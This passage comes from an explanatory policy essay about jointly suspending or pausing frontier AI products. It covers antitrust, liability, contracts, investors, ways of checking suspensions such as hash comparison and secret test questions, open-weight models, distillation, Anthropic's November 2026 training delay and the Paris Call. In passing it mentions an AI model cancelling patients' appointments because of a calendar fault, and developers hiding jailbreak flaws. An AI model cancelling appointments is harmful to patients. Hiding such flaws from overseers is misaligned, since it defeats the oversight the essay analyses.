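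European law raises a similar difficulty. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. It allows some agreements that bring technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restriction goes no further than necessary. A short suspension to repair a shared fault is more likely to meet that test than an open-ended slowdown, but the companies would have to prove that it did. If the European Commission instead used its power to request a withdrawal, each company could respond to the Commission without an agreement with its rivals.

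### Lawsuits, contracts, investors and bans

Liability, like antitrust law, gives companies a reason not to warn each other about risks. A risk notice records what its sender knew and when, and an injured patient could use it as evidence in a lawsuit.

A competitor that receives a notice has a similar problem. Before the notice arrives, it can argue that it did not know its assistant might cancel appointments. After that, it has to test the assistant or explain why it did not. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that nobody sent such notices, although that would leave patients worse off.

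Lawmakers could protect companies that issue warnings by barring plaintiffs from using a risk notice to prove that a product was defective. Plaintiffs could still use the notice to show that a company knew of a danger and did nothing. Under a similar rule in US federal courts, a plaintiff generally cannot use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove a defect, since companies might otherwise avoid making improvements.

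Complete immunity from liability would go too far. Amodei argues that obeying AI safety laws should not protect companies from liability, and that they should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him and agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under that standard, a prompt warning could help a developer's defence as evidence of care.

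Contracts that promise continuous service can make a suspension expensive. Suppose a developer has 2,000 business customers that each pay $10,000 a month, and it has promised to refund a quarter of that month's fee if the service is available less than 95% of the time. A three-day suspension in a 30-day month reduces availability to 90%, so the developer owes $5 million. If the contract excuses interruptions that a government orders but not voluntary ones, the developer can avoid these refunds by waiting for an order.

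Developers would probably have different contracts with their customers. One might be able to suspend its product within an hour, while another has to give 30 days' notice. The first would then lose business for a month before the second suspended its own product. Each developer could avoid this by including in its contracts the emergency exceptions that *Deployment Corrections* recommends, without discussing the terms with its rivals.

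Investors may object to lost sales. Alaga and Schuett think developers can overcome this objection, because investors will have few good alternatives if all the leading companies pause. This argument is much weaker if only one company pauses. A joint pause could also leave buyers without alternatives, which antitrust law tries to prevent. Alaga and Schuett also expect investors to care about appearing responsible, but offer no evidence of how investors have reacted to a pause.

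Investors' hopes can also make outsiders suspicious of a proposed slowdown. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei published his September essay. Even if Amodei is sincere, a slowdown could help Anthropic keep its lead. This suspicion would be easier to answer if an independent body decided when to pause.

Fable 5 was suspended while rival models that could do the same things stayed on sale, which gave developers another reason to hide flaws. Suppose a developer thinks that reporting a jailbreak carries a 2% chance of a ban that would cost it $500 million. The expected cost of reporting is $10 million, so the developer may prefer to install a filter quietly. That protects its own customers but leaves rivals with the same flaw unwarned.

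Failing to report a risk can also hurt a developer, since the government can restore the controls on Fable 5 if Anthropic breaks its promise to report malicious activity. Officials could encourage reporting by giving developers a fixed period to repair a flaw, unless the danger was immediate, and by testing every product that might share it. A developer would then know that reporting a flaw would not make it the only company under a ban.

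### Checking that everyone has stopped

If several developers agree to suspend a product, each will want proof that the others have done it. A suspension is easier to check than a pause in training, because training happens out of sight. Anyone with an account can send a hosted model a message and see whether it responds, as Simon Willison did once a minute when Fable 5 shut down.

But such a check could miss a model that the developer still supplies under another name, to selected customers or to its own staff. If the developers have agreed to install a filter, a tester needs the dangerous prompts to check whether it works, and sharing them creates another risk.

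After a repair, the auditor also has to confirm that customers get the version it tested. Alaga and Schuett point out that OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one that outside testers had examined. The auditor can have the cloud company compare hashes of the two versions. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the model's files changes. The auditor can also put the same secret questions to both versions and compare the answers. It has to repeat either check whenever the developer updates the model.

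People inside the company could see more. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers or giving an auditor the right to read documents and interview staff. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that independent evaluators work inside a company and see much of what employees see. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Developers may worry about trade secrets, and criminals may find it easier to steal a model from an auditor than from its developer.

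Proof of a breach is useful only if the penalty is large enough to deter one. Suppose a contract fines a developer $50 million for restarting early, and the product earns $10 million a day. If the suspension has more than five days to run, the developer makes more money by restarting and paying the fine. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue. They also mention that cloud companies could cut off computing power, though this would not affect a developer with its own data centres.

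Some companies will not take part, just as some have not joined the Frontier Model Forum. Alaga and Schuett advise that companies that refuse should not face retaliation, because this could add to the antitrust problem. A government can require companies in its own country to take part, but it needs other governments to do the same.

Nobody can suspend an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Alaga and Schuett therefore want participating developers to supply their most advanced models through an API rather than release the weights. If one of the three models in the example at the start were open-weight, suspending the other two would stop only 60 of the 300 attacks.

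The delay before open-weight models catch up can still be valuable. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that they were four to seven months behind in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to Just Security. If only hosted models have a dangerous new ability, their developers can use that time to repair software while keeping the ability from most criminals. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, a joint suspension is nearly as disruptive but brings much less benefit.

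Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can shorten the time a company needs to copy a new ability. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Fable in developing its model Kimi K3. A company needs access to only one model that has the ability. If two American developers limit access to their models and a third does not, other companies can still distill the third's model, which can make the first two developers' limits much less effective.

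### Anthropic's pauses in November 2026 and the Paris Call

A developer can avoid most of the problems of an agreement by acting alone. For example, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

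Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

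These were unilateral decisions about future models. They did not depend on other developers pausing, and they took no existing product away from customers. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, and he wants legislation that would set the pace for everyone.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and other developers could continue training, so most of the effect plausibly disappeared. The estimate comes from a model of future progress and cannot be checked yet. It also leaves out other possible benefits, such as making the next model harder to steal.

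The delay might have a larger effect if it persuaded others to take similar steps. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz accepts that this sometimes works, but considers Anthropic's standards far too low and objects that the company is also racing to build superintelligence. When rival products share a dangerous flaw, companies may also copy good practices too slowly.

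Some governments and companies have taken a small step towards faster warnings. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

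A shared alert could reach companies outside the Frontier Model Forum and allow governments to respond together. But the promise is to report incidents, so a developer that finds the calendar fault in a test, before any patient is harmed, may not have to report it.
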